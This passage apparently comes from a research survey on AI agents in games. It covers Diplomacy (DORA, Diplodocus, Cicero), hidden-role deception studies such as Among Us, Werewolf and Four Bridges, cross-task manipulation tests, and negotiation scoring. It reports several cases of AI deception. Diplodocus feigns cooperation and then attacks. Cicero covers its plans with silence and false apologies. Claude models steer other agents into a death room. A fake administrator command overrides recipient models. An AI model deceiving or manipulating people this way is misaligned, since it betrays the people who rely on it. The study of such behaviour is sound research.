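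If the agent meets people who always ask for 50, it asks for 90 as Red and gets nothing, and asks for 10 as Blue and gets 10. Its average falls from 50 to 5, while people playing one another average 50. More self-play wouldn't help, because none of its copies ever asks for 50.

Diplomacy has the same problem. The seven scores always add up to 100%, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. To do this, they must agree on details such as which unit attacks and which supports it, and a group of agents may settle these in ways that outsiders don't expect. Self-play alone did produce superhuman agents for six-player poker. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that this may be because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

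### An agent that had never seen a human game

Facebook's AI researchers tested the theory with DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*). They first entered it in a two-player variant, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against it as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged a luck-adjusted 78% of the score over 26 games.

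But DORA only approximated the equilibrium. A program trained to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time, so a superhuman agent can still have weaknesses that its human opponents don't find.

The researchers then trained a version of DORA for the seven-player game, along with another agent that learned first from human games and then improved through self-play. They tested agents by placing one agent in a game with six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent built on data from human games, was a rough substitute for human players.

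| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Agent that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began with human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot would look very weak in an arena filled mostly with DORAs. DORA scores slightly less than an equal share when most of the other players are SearchBots. Two DORAs trained in the same way from different random starting points also do badly in games with each other, which suggests that each training run develops its own conventions.

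### Keeping an agent close to human play

A year later, Meta's researchers kept self-play but penalised the agent for straying from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the resulting agent Diplodocus. In simplified form, its method predicts moves like this:

chance of a move ∝ how often people choose it × e^(expected score / λ)

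The number λ sets how much weight human habits get. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B leads to an expected score 2 percentage points higher. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives B a 12% chance. With λ at 0.01 the chance is 45%, and with λ at 0.0001 the player almost always chooses B. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and after the opening turn it uses 0.0001 itself. It therefore plays almost entirely for points while predicting that others will keep many of their human habits.

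Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which had trained against a program that imitates people. Each agent played 50 no-press games, with six human opponents per game. The 62 people who took part ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included one AI agent but not which player it was. The four agents also played in a mixed pool of programs.

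| Agent | Average score among programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The results against humans have standard errors of three to four points, so they don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. But DORA, which had beaten top players in the two-player game, scored no better than an equal share among people of mixed ability.

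This is the closest Diplomacy comes to a test of criterion validity, and the arena does well. The agents' rankings against programs and against people differ only in the order of the two versions of Diplodocus, which were practically tied. The rank correlation is 0.8, though four agents don't provide much evidence. The choice of programs probably mattered too. Nearly all the agents in the comparison had drawn on human games in some way, and a pool of DORAs would have favoured very different agents. A Diplomacy arena may predict results against people fairly well if its other players behave roughly as people do.

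Even without messages, Diplodocus could win people's trust. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Diplodocus's successor, describes playing Austria against Diplodocus's Italy. Diplodocus invaded one of his home centres early on, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, although this served no tactical purpose. He took the support as an offer to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. One player's recollection can't show how often this happened, but it suggests that some apparent tactical skill consists of influencing what other players expect.

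### Cicero in an online league

Meta's next agent, Cicero, played the full game, including messages between players. It combines a planner similar to Diplodocus with a fairly small language model trained on 40,408 human games with conversations. The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player will do, and chooses Cicero's orders. It also picks moves for the player Cicero is writing to that would help Cicero and that the player seems likely to accept. The language model writes a message that fits these plans. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plans or give away too much.

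Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league in 2022 without telling its 82 opponents that they were playing an AI. It sent about 130 messages a game, according to Meta. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. No opponent's messages during the games suggested that they had noticed they were playing an AI.

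These results show that an agent can negotiate in ordinary language with strangers and finish well ahead of most of them, but they don't show how much the negotiation contributed. Diplodocus had scored about as well against people without sending any messages, though it faced different players in a different variant of the game. Cicero also planned its messages only for the current turn, without considering how they might affect relationships later in the game. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure of five-minute negotiation periods may have helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

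### Did Cicero win by talking?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate Cicero's tactics from its communication. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, and this time the people knew that AI agents were present.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. A typical game had about four Ciceros among its seven players, so the people may also have been the outsiders. Still, for every power, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

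To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their intended orders before each round of talks, and they took Cicero's intentions from its planner. They used software to find messages that suggested a move. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient made that move without having planned it beforehand. For example, if Germany planned to sail to the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested it, the researchers counted that as England persuading Germany.

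| Who made the suggestion | To whom | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

About 8% of messages from both people and Cicero were attempts to persuade, or roughly 180 attempts by people on other people and 560 by Cicero on people. The gap between 21.1% and 10.9% is therefore unlikely to be due to luck.

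The gap may still overstate Cicero's weakness at persuasion. People could often tell which players were AI agents, and as in the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, they may have treated those players worse for that reason alone. Cicero's planner also tends to suggest moves that the other player is likely to make anyway, and the measure doesn't count a suggestion as a success if the player had already planned the move. Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages per seat as people did, so it could change as many plans in total despite the lower rate. The study supports the claim that Cicero's suggestions were less effective than people's, but it can't fully separate the effect of the wording from the effect of people's attitude to the sender.

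The results on deception are less certain. The software flagged broken promises in about 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. But only about half of the flagged messages were really broken promises, and the software missed lies about alliances. People suspected lies in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's, so a reputation for honesty can't explain Cicero's wins. By their own account, people lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other.

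Cicero could mislead people without breaking a promise. Zijlstra recalls that when Cicero planned something an ally would dislike, its filters often blocked every honest message, so it fell silent. It would then open the next turn with something like an apology for not seeing the ally's message in time. Allies often accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero, at least the first time. The software wouldn't count the silence as a broken promise, because Cicero had promised nothing.

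The most direct evidence that tactics mattered more than messages comes from 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were ordinary Cicero messages, messages limited to game actions, or random messages from old human games. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 extra supply centres. The most useful type of message was worth only 0.2 more than random messages, a difference that could be due to chance.

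But no people took part in those 180 games. Copies of Cicero share a planner and can predict each other fairly well without talking, whereas a human ally might quickly abandon a partner who sends random messages. The games therefore show that Cicero doesn't need sensible conversation to do well among its copies, but conversation may still have helped it in the online league.

Among human Diplomacy players, the use of negotiation tactics correlates weakly with success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label eight tactics in messages from human games, including building rapport, apologising and discussing moves. The correlations between using a tactic and gaining supply centres that year ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, with discussion of moves highest. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6%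 of the variation in gains. It is also unclear whether the tactics cause the gains, because a player whose plans are going well may have more to talk about. Li and colleagues also found that language models used a different mix of tactics from people, and that further training on human games brought their mix closer to the human one.

### Language models take over the board

Cicero needed a planner built for Diplomacy, and general-purpose language models long struggled even with the rules. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three OpenAI models could finish a minimal single-player version of the game. Later that year, in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues rewrote the description of the board so that even fairly small models could play full games and exchange messages.

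Each model played France 20 times against six copies of the same small model, Devstral-Small, and was ranked by a game score that combined years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. The score correlated at 0.65 with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for chatbots' answers, so the ranking partly reflects general capability. Instructions also strongly affected performance, as more aggressive prompts raised Devstral-Small's own record as France from three wins in ten to nine in ten.

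OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best. Without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be chance. With messages, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. That is possible, but the difference between the two leads could also be luck. If the difference is real, o3's skill at keeping allies lost it points, and a ranking by game score would hide that skill.

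Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion. One model played Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, and had one round of messages to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey succeeded about as often as the best of these and improved relations more than twice as much. The recipients were all copies of Mistral-Small, another small model. A person would probably dismiss the fake command, and nobody has checked whether the other approaches rank in the same order with human Diplomacy players.

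Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the best-performing models learned to lie and betray. This doesn't show that lying made them win, that people would have believed them, or that models that deceive well at Diplomacy also deceive well in other games.

Some researchers now train language models on Diplomacy. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports surpassing Cicero with 1.5% of its training data. The method trains a model to choose orders one unit at a time, so the result is evidence about tactics and provides little about negotiation. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that learn by playing Diplomacy with each other. Its hypotheses include that, during training, the models' messages come to contain more explicit exchanges of favours, more treaty language and more diplomacy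 in foreign languages. If these changes occur, they could be useful habits, or conventions like DORA's that work mainly among models trained together.

In current AI Diplomacy events, people tend to coach the models instead of playing against them. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* announces a tournament in which people write the prompts and models play. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an ongoing league, language-model agents control all seven powers. No published study appears to have tested several of today's general-purpose models against people in Diplomacy. The best evidence from games against people therefore still comes from Diplodocus and Cicero, whose strength came largely from planners that most language models don't have.

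### What a win over people is evidence for

Beating people at Diplomacy shows that an agent's play works with human conventions, and DORA's results show that this can't be assumed. It also shows that the agent's orders, messages and timing together were better than its opponents' in that format. A win doesn't show that the agent is persuasive, because good orders can make up for weak messages. Cicero beat people even though its suggestions changed their plans about half as often as suggestions from human players did.

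A cleaner test would enter two versions of one agent in games against people, with the same planner but different messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games between people and a version of Cicero that could communicate only about moves, which would be far too few. The standard errors from the Diplodocus tournament imply that an agent's score has a standard deviation of about 28 points across games. At that level of variation, detecting a 5-point benefit from better messages with 80% power would take about 500 games with each version, and detecting a 10-point benefit would take about 125.

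Recording people's plans before and after they talk requires far fewer games, because a single game contains hundreds of messages. It also measures persuasion directly, so an agent that plans well gets no credit for arguments that didn't change anyone's plans.

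## Does a model that deceives well in one game deceive well elsewhere?

Cicero probably won at Diplomacy more through good orders than through lies, so its wins are a poor measure of how well an agent deceives. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia, Avalon and Among Us look like better tests, because some players have to mislead the others to win. If deception is one general skill, the models that deceive best in one of these games should also deceive best in other games and outside games.

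### What goes into a win

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game Among Us to the video game Minecraft, with two impostors hiding among six crewmates. The crewmates win by finishing a set of tasks or voting out both impostors. The impostors win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number, or by lasting until time runs out. When a player reports a body, the survivors meet, argue and vote.

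An impostor's win rate therefore depends on much more than lying. In one set of 192 games, the crewmates won 105 times, 98 of them by finishing their tasks and only seven by voting out both impostors. Ahn and colleagues also trained a small model on games that crewmates had won. Against one impostor model, its win rate rose from 13% to 50%, but it still voted out 19% of impostors. Each figure comes from 16 games, so the numbers are rough, but the model seems to have improved at its tasks but not at catching liars.

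Twelve models also played one another in both roles, over 1,152 games. Models that won more often as impostors tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. Both roles require navigating, remembering who was where and following an argument, so much of an impostor's win rate probably reflects general competence.

The set-up also affects how often impostors win. When GPT-4.1 mini played both sides, changing only how the crewmates remembered and planned cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%. GPT-5 mini's win rate as an impostor fell from 58% to 21% when it was set to reason for longer, apparently because it kept waiting for a chance to kill without witnesses while the crew finished its tasks.

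Weak opponents can also make a model look good at deception. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), the werewolves won 70 of 100 games of Werewolf, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. The villagers' average suspicion of the werewolves was 46%, lower than their suspicion of the seer (54%) and the doctor (52%), who were on their own side. We can't tell from the win rate whether the werewolves lied well or the villagers judged badly.

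Counting lies instead of wins causes other problems. When Agarwal and colleagues asked players to label their own statements, werewolves called 76% of theirs deceptive. But villagers, who have no secret role to protect, called 71% of theirs deceptive, apparently because they included hedging and cautious omissions. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used roles instead of self-labels, comparing the language of werewolves and villagers in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. Five judge models identified the speaker's side from a single message 61 to 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. As Cui and colleagues point out, a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be wrong, so identifying the side is not the same as identifying a lie.

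Even in the same game, Among Us, two studies found that models deceive in different ways. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games among copies of Llama 3.2 and classed 91% of the deceptive messages as vague or evasive. In the Minecraft version, evasive talk made up about 0.6% of deceptive acts and outright falsehoods 37%. The studies used different categories, and the Minecraft count includes physical acts such as pretending to work, but these differences can't easily explain so large a gap. In the text-only games, the number of impostors and the number of players voted out predicted who won, but the amount of each kind of deception did not.

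### Different tasks, different rankings

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tests this more directly by measuring manipulation in several settings to see whether the same models stand out. It used six models, six tasks and 13,590 scenarios, and varied the instructions (from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission), the incentive, and the difficulty of succeeding honestly. For instance, a seller can tell the truth and still make the sale if the product is good, but not if it is defective.

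| Task | What counted as manipulation | What changed it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating one's valuation of a resource by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Village | Putting less into a shared pool | Instructions |
| Inbox | Hiding emails on a topic the company wants to suppress | Instructions |
| Debate | Moving three model jurors towards a false claim | Difficulty |
| Sales | Giving a buyer false or misleading answers | Difficulty |
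| Committee | Privately overrating a favoured candidate | Difficulty |

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models on each of the first five tasks, using the scenarios that permitted manipulation. The rank correlations averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs of tasks. Debate correlated at −0.54 with sales and −0.60 with the village, and no pair correlated above 0.55. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement across nine persuasion tests.

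The result is weaker than it sounds because six models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. For a single pair of tasks, the correlation would have to be above about 0.89 or below about −0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The average over ten pairs is more informative, but by a rough calculation its 95% interval still runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. The study is good evidence against a very strong tendency to manipulate that is shared across tasks, but a moderate one is still possible.

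It also provides little evidence about skill. Except in debate, where the score depends on changing the jurors' minds, the scores record how often or how far a model manipulates, not whether the manipulation works. In the sales task, the buyer is a script that asks five fixed questions, so no lie to it can succeed or fail. The two most negative correlations both involve debate, so they compare how well models mislead in one task with how often or how far they manipulate in another. A model could easily be good at misleading jurors but disinclined to manipulate in the other task.

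Zaman and colleagues also divide the tasks into two kinds, which differ in what most affects how often models manipulate. Instructions and incentives mattered most in bargaining, the village and the inbox, where a model can misrepresent what it will do or act against someone's interests. When the penalty for overstating a valuation was large enough to make lying unprofitable, five of the six models almost stopped lying, while the sixth, Llama 3.3, hardly changed. The difficulty of the case mattered most in debate, sales and the committee, where a model distorts the facts of a case.

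Incentives and framing drive false promises, while difficulty drives false claims. But these labels don't fit some tasks well, since overstating a valuation is ordinarily a false claim, and a villager can contribute nothing without having promised anything. The difference between the two groups was also not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the small number of tasks (p = 0.106).

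Zaman and colleagues used the inbox task to test this division. Before running it, they registered a prediction that instructions would matter at least twice as much as difficulty. Instructions turned out to matter about six times as much. A successful advance prediction is stronger evidence than a pattern found afterwards, but this one was fairly safe because the most permissive instruction explicitly told the model that it could hide the emails.

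### Are models better liars than people?

The claim by Kao and colleagues that models deceive better than humans in Mafia already had thin support, and the day-by-day results weaken it further. The researchers gave their detector, GPT-4 Turbo, each game several times, first with the transcript up to the end of day one, then up to day two, and so on. Its overall success rates, 52% for model games and 59% for human ones, are averages over all these readings, so a four-day game counts four times. Day two is the last point at which every game is still included:

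| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |

On day two the models had an advantage of about six percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 30 points in their favour to 19 points against them. By day four the humans were harder to catch, but with so few games, neither result means much.

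The detector also read transcripts of very different lengths. A human game averaged about 430 words and a model game nearly 30,000. Kao and colleagues reply that the length can't have overwhelmed the detector, because it did better when it saw more days. But it could have improved without getting any better at spotting lies, because later days also reveal more of the players killed at night. The mafia never kill their own members, so the detector can rule out every victim. By day four of a ten-player game, three nights have passed, and someone guessing at random among the seven remaining candidates would find at least one mafia member 52% of the time, compared with 38% at the start.

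Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the models playing as mafia were hiding among copies of themselves, which write in much the same way, while the humans were hiding among other humans. A model that blends in with its copies might stand out in a group of people typing six words at a time. A fairer test would put models and people in the same games and record whom the people vote out. Kao and colleagues cite an earlier Werewolf study by Xu, Yu and colleagues that did mix them. However, its players spoke in fixed turns, which may have suited the models, and it compared win rates, which have the problems described above.

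### Deception without a liar's role

The rules of Werewolf give some players a deceptive role. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models deceive without being assigned such a role. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing a food room get 1 each, three or more get nothing, and anyone in the death room loses a point. One agent secretly learns which room is the death room and can choose whether to warn the others.

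Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times, and they acted deceptively in 73% of runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes saying nothing. Grok mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent someone else to the death room. The two Claude models usually went further and proposed the death room to another agent. A direct lie about a room's safety, or about what the agent knew, was the main behaviour in only one of the 392 runs.

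Casey and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, telling all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 100% to 18% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 90% to zero, while Claude Fable 5's and Grok's stayed high. Two Claude models that had looked identical now had very different rates in the same game with the same payoffs. A rate this sensitive to wording is unlikely to carry over unchanged to a different task.

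Four Bridges also shows that the result of a game can be a poor measure of deceptive skill. In runs where the informed agent openly named the death room, at least one other agent still walked into it 81% of the time, compared with 95% in the other runs. Many agents didn't believe the warning. Most of a deceiver's apparent success in this game would therefore occur even without deception.

A model that counts as deceptive because it breaks promises may not be trying to deceive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six short games from economics. Each model read that it had publicly announced a move, saw the other players' announcements and then chose its real move in private. On average, the models departed from the announced move 56.6% of the time.

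Some of these broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, a bar is fun if fewer than half the players go. Suppose one of five players has said it will go and the model has said it will stay at home. If the model goes, it gains $10 and the other player at the bar still has a good time. Models broke their promises in 73% of cases where they could gain without harming the group, compared with 38% where the gain came at the group's expense.

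Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 of the broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations didn't mention the promise or didn't acknowledge breaking it. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because the researchers assigned the promises instead of letting the models make them, and the prompt told the model to maximise its payout and give brief reasoning. A model may also notice that it is breaking a promise without writing that down. Still, a model that picks the best-paying move and ignores an earlier promise isn't showing much skill at deceit, even though its broken promises count as lies in the results.

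### Is a lie in a game really a lie?

One objection is that a high score in a hidden-role game such as Werewolf is no evidence of whether a model would lie to a customer, because the players have agreed to be lied to and a werewolf must deceive them to do its task. The objection also applies in part to Four Bridges, which doesn't assign a liar's role but tells the informed agent that its knowledge is secret and that it should maximise its score. Casey and colleagues accept that a model may take deception less seriously in a game than in real use, but they expect similar behaviour wherever a model has a goal and private information.

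The usual reply is that deception takes the same skill no matter who permits it. Someone playing a werewolf has to invent a story, keep it consistent and work out what the others already know, and so does a swindler. A model that can do this in a game could presumably do it for a criminal who asks.

A model's willingness to deceive can differ between tasks. In Zaman and colleagues' bargaining task, Claude Opus 4.7 overstated its valuation about 12% of the time, but in the inbox task it hid almost no emails, even with explicit permission. It is plausible that the ability to deceive carries over from one setting to another, but this is mostly untested. Some skills that win hidden-role games, such as killing out of sight or pretending to do a task, have no obvious use in a conversation with a customer. Ahn and colleagues call the deception they measure "game-bounded" and leave its transfer to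 human conversation for future work.

### Looking for a link outside games

Ahn and colleagues appear to have made the only direct comparison between how well models deceive in a game and how honest they are outside it. They gave twelve models MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict something it believes and counts how often it stays truthful. More honest models tended to be slightly worse impostors, but the correlation was only −0.16 (p = 0.61). Kimi-K2.5 and one of Google's Gemma 4 models had similar honesty scores, 58 and 55, yet Kimi won 67% of its games as an impostor and Gemma won 37%.

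With twelve models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.45, so a fairly strong link could still exist. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that MASK misses some deception, because it checks a response against one particular statement while the model may be lying about something else. The paper adds that this matters less for comparing models, which is what Ahn and colleagues used MASK for.

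The permitted-play objection would also predict a weak correlation, because MASK measures whether a model gives in to pressure to lie, while an impostor's win rate partly measures how well it plays when lying is allowed. A better test of the skill argument would compare how well models deceive in both settings. Researchers could take each model's success as an impostor, subtract the success expected from its results as a crewmate, and check whether the remainder predicts how often people believe its lies in ordinary conversation.

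The best evidence for a connection comes from changing models instead of comparing them. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) pushed Llama 3.3's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while it ran. When they did this to the two impostors in Among Us, the impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one method and 20% with another. The methods caused no measurable loss of ability elsewhere, so the impostors probably lost because they had stopped deceiving. This is consistent with Milkowski and Weninger's finding that the amount of deception didn't predict wins. When every impostor hides its role, a little more or less evasion may not matter, but an impostor that won't hide it at all is likely to lose.

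Casey and colleagues applied one of these methods to another model, Qwen3.6-27B, in Four Bridges. The model's deception rate fell from 86% to zero at the method's strongest setting. A separate kind of honesty training reduced the rate to 6%. The developers of both methods built them using situations in which a model reports on itself and did not use games, so dishonesty in the two settings seems to share some internal mechanisms.

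Even if one adjustment suppresses lying in every setting, the models that lie most skilfully in Among Us may be unremarkable at deceiving people in conversation. Similarly, a few drinks make a person worse at both driving and typing, but the best drivers aren't necessarily the best typists.

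## Does the negotiator who wins more of the surplus negotiate better?

In most bargaining arenas, nothing carries over from one deal to the next, just as a model that lies in Werewolf starts its next game with a clean record. In a real negotiation, a contractor who feels cheated may turn down the next job or warn others. An arena that scores only payoffs doesn't measure these effects, so its top-ranked model could be using tactics that would cost a real client money later.

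### What people value besides the terms

Researchers use the term subjective value for how a negotiator feels afterwards about the deal, themselves, the process and the relationship. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, developed a questionnaire to measure it, the Subjective Value Inventory. They first asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what mattered to them in their own negotiations. Half of them didn't mention tangible results, such as the price, at all. Fifteen negotiation experts then sorted 40 examples from the answers into groups, which became the four parts of the inventory:

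| Part | Examples of what people valued |
|---|---|
| Feelings about the outcome | Winning, getting a product of high quality |
| Feelings about the self | Saving face, doing the right thing |
| Feelings about the process | Fair treatment, being listened to |
| Feelings about the relationship | Trust, not damaging the relationship |

Curhan and colleagues used answers from 141 students to choose four questions for each part of their questionnaire, and confirmed its structure with another 272. They then tried it on 104 business students who had negotiated a sale of recycling equipment. The points students earned correlated at only 0.25 with their feelings about the outcome, and not significantly with the other three parts. People rarely learn what the other side would have accepted, so they are poor judges of how well they did.

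A payoff ranking is therefore a poor measure of subjective value. But the weak link also means that taking a large share doesn't necessarily leave the other side unhappy.

### Do the feelings predict anything?

Weeks later, the same 104 students rated their earlier counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grades. Students who had felt better about the negotiation were more willing to team up with that counterpart. The points they had earned did not predict their preference.

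In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) surveyed people who had negotiated job offers. A year later, those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms had no apparent effect on any of these, not even satisfaction with pay. An employer that saves a little by bargaining harshly could lose more if the new employee soon wants to leave.

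Because this was a survey, it can't show that the feelings caused the later attitudes. A considerate employer may be pleasant both to negotiate with and to work for, and cheerful people may rate everything highly. The survey also measured whether people intended to leave, not whether they left.

Good feelings after one negotiation can also affect the next. In the two-round study reported in *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people who felt better after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart, even when the researchers controlled for first-round payoffs. Pleasing the other side could therefore help or hurt a negotiator, because a contented counterpart may help create more value next time but may also claim more of it. Vaccaro and Curhan add that success can lead to pride that harms later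 performance.

### A competition that scored more than payoffs

MIT's 2025 negotiation competition scored agents on subjective value as well as payoffs. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) describes the results. The 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, wrote the agents' instructions. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions and can't show which model negotiates best.

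In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In every scenario, each agent played both roles against every other agent, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds. Depending on the scenario, 63 to 75% ended in a deal.

The researchers scored each agent on four measures:

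- the value it claimed for itself
- the total value it created with its counterpart, in the two contract scenarios
- its counterpart's subjective value, from the inventory
- the number of messages it needed

A failed price negotiation counted as zero value claimed. A failed contract negotiation gave each side 500 points, out of a possible 3,500.

GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (assertiveness about one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the instructions, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

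Across all negotiations, warmer agents claimed more value, created more value with their counterparts and left them with higher subjective value. More dominant agents also claimed more in the price negotiations, but dominance had no significant effect on the other main outcomes.

Warm agents came out ahead because they reached more deals. Among contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points and more dominant agents earned more. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 75% of the time and gains 40 points from each one, while a tough agent reaches a deal 60% of the time and gains 45. The warm agent averages 30 points per negotiation and the tough one 27, although the tough agent's deals are better. Comparing only successful deals may also be slightly unfair to warm agents, because they may reach poor deals in difficult negotiations where a tougher agent would have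 reached none.

Warmth should therefore help more when talks break down more often. Without planning, models in PieArena reached deals 79 to 97% of the time, so there were fewer failed talks for warmth to prevent. According to Walsh, Curhan also expects warmth to matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with rudeness.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries that illustrate the pattern. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, regardless of fairness or how others saw it. Its counterparts often walked away, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving a good impression. However, the competition measured impressions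 only straight after each negotiation, and a person who later learned why it had built rapport might feel differently.

Scoring several outcomes changed which agents did well. The entrant that used injected instructions got low ratings from its counterparts, which hurt its overall ranking despite the value it claimed. An agent could also earn a high payoff and leave a good impression. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations received the second-highest subjective value ratings.

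Entrants chose their own instructions, so warmth may have coincided with other strengths, such as a better understanding of negotiation. Vaccaro and Curhan propose experiments that set an agent's warmth and dominance directly, which would separate the effects of these traits from those of other strengths. They also describe mixed evidence from human negotiators. In one study, communicating warmly in price negotiations led to worse economic results, while in another, showing positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions.

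The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing their first-round results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. If so, people who tune agents to climb a leaderboard may make them harsher even when harshness doesn't help.

### What does it mean when a model reports its feelings?

The subjective value scores in the competition came from models filling in a questionnaire written for people. It is more useful to read the answers as predictions of how a person would have felt after the same conversation than as reports of what the models felt. Nothing in the competition tests whether the models felt what they reported.

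Vaccaro and colleagues checked this second reading. They took transcripts from people who had negotiated with another person or an AI and then completed the inventory. A model read each transcript, took the person's role and answered the same questions without seeing the person's answers. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.58 across 228 comparisons.

That correlation is high enough to be useful for comparing averages, but the model's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in people's ratings. A correlation also doesn't show whether the model's ratings are generally higher or lower than people's. The check covered conversations that included at least one person, whereas the competition's ratings describe conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini.

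In those conversations, expressions of gratitude and positive language were associated with higher subjective value. People might respond the same way, but a model may give credit for polite phrases that a person would skim over, much as some simulated persuadees respond to formatting.

More importantly, the ratings had no consequences. The inventory is useful for people partly because their ratings predict whom they later choose to work with. The competition's agents never chose whether to deal with a counterpart again, so nobody knows whether their ratings would predict that choice.

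### Lies and reputation in PieArena

PieArena also evaluates more than the payoff. Zhu and colleagues had language models read the transcripts, with the negotiating models' identities hidden, and assess each negotiator's lies and reputation. The researchers checked these assessments against those of other models and of people.

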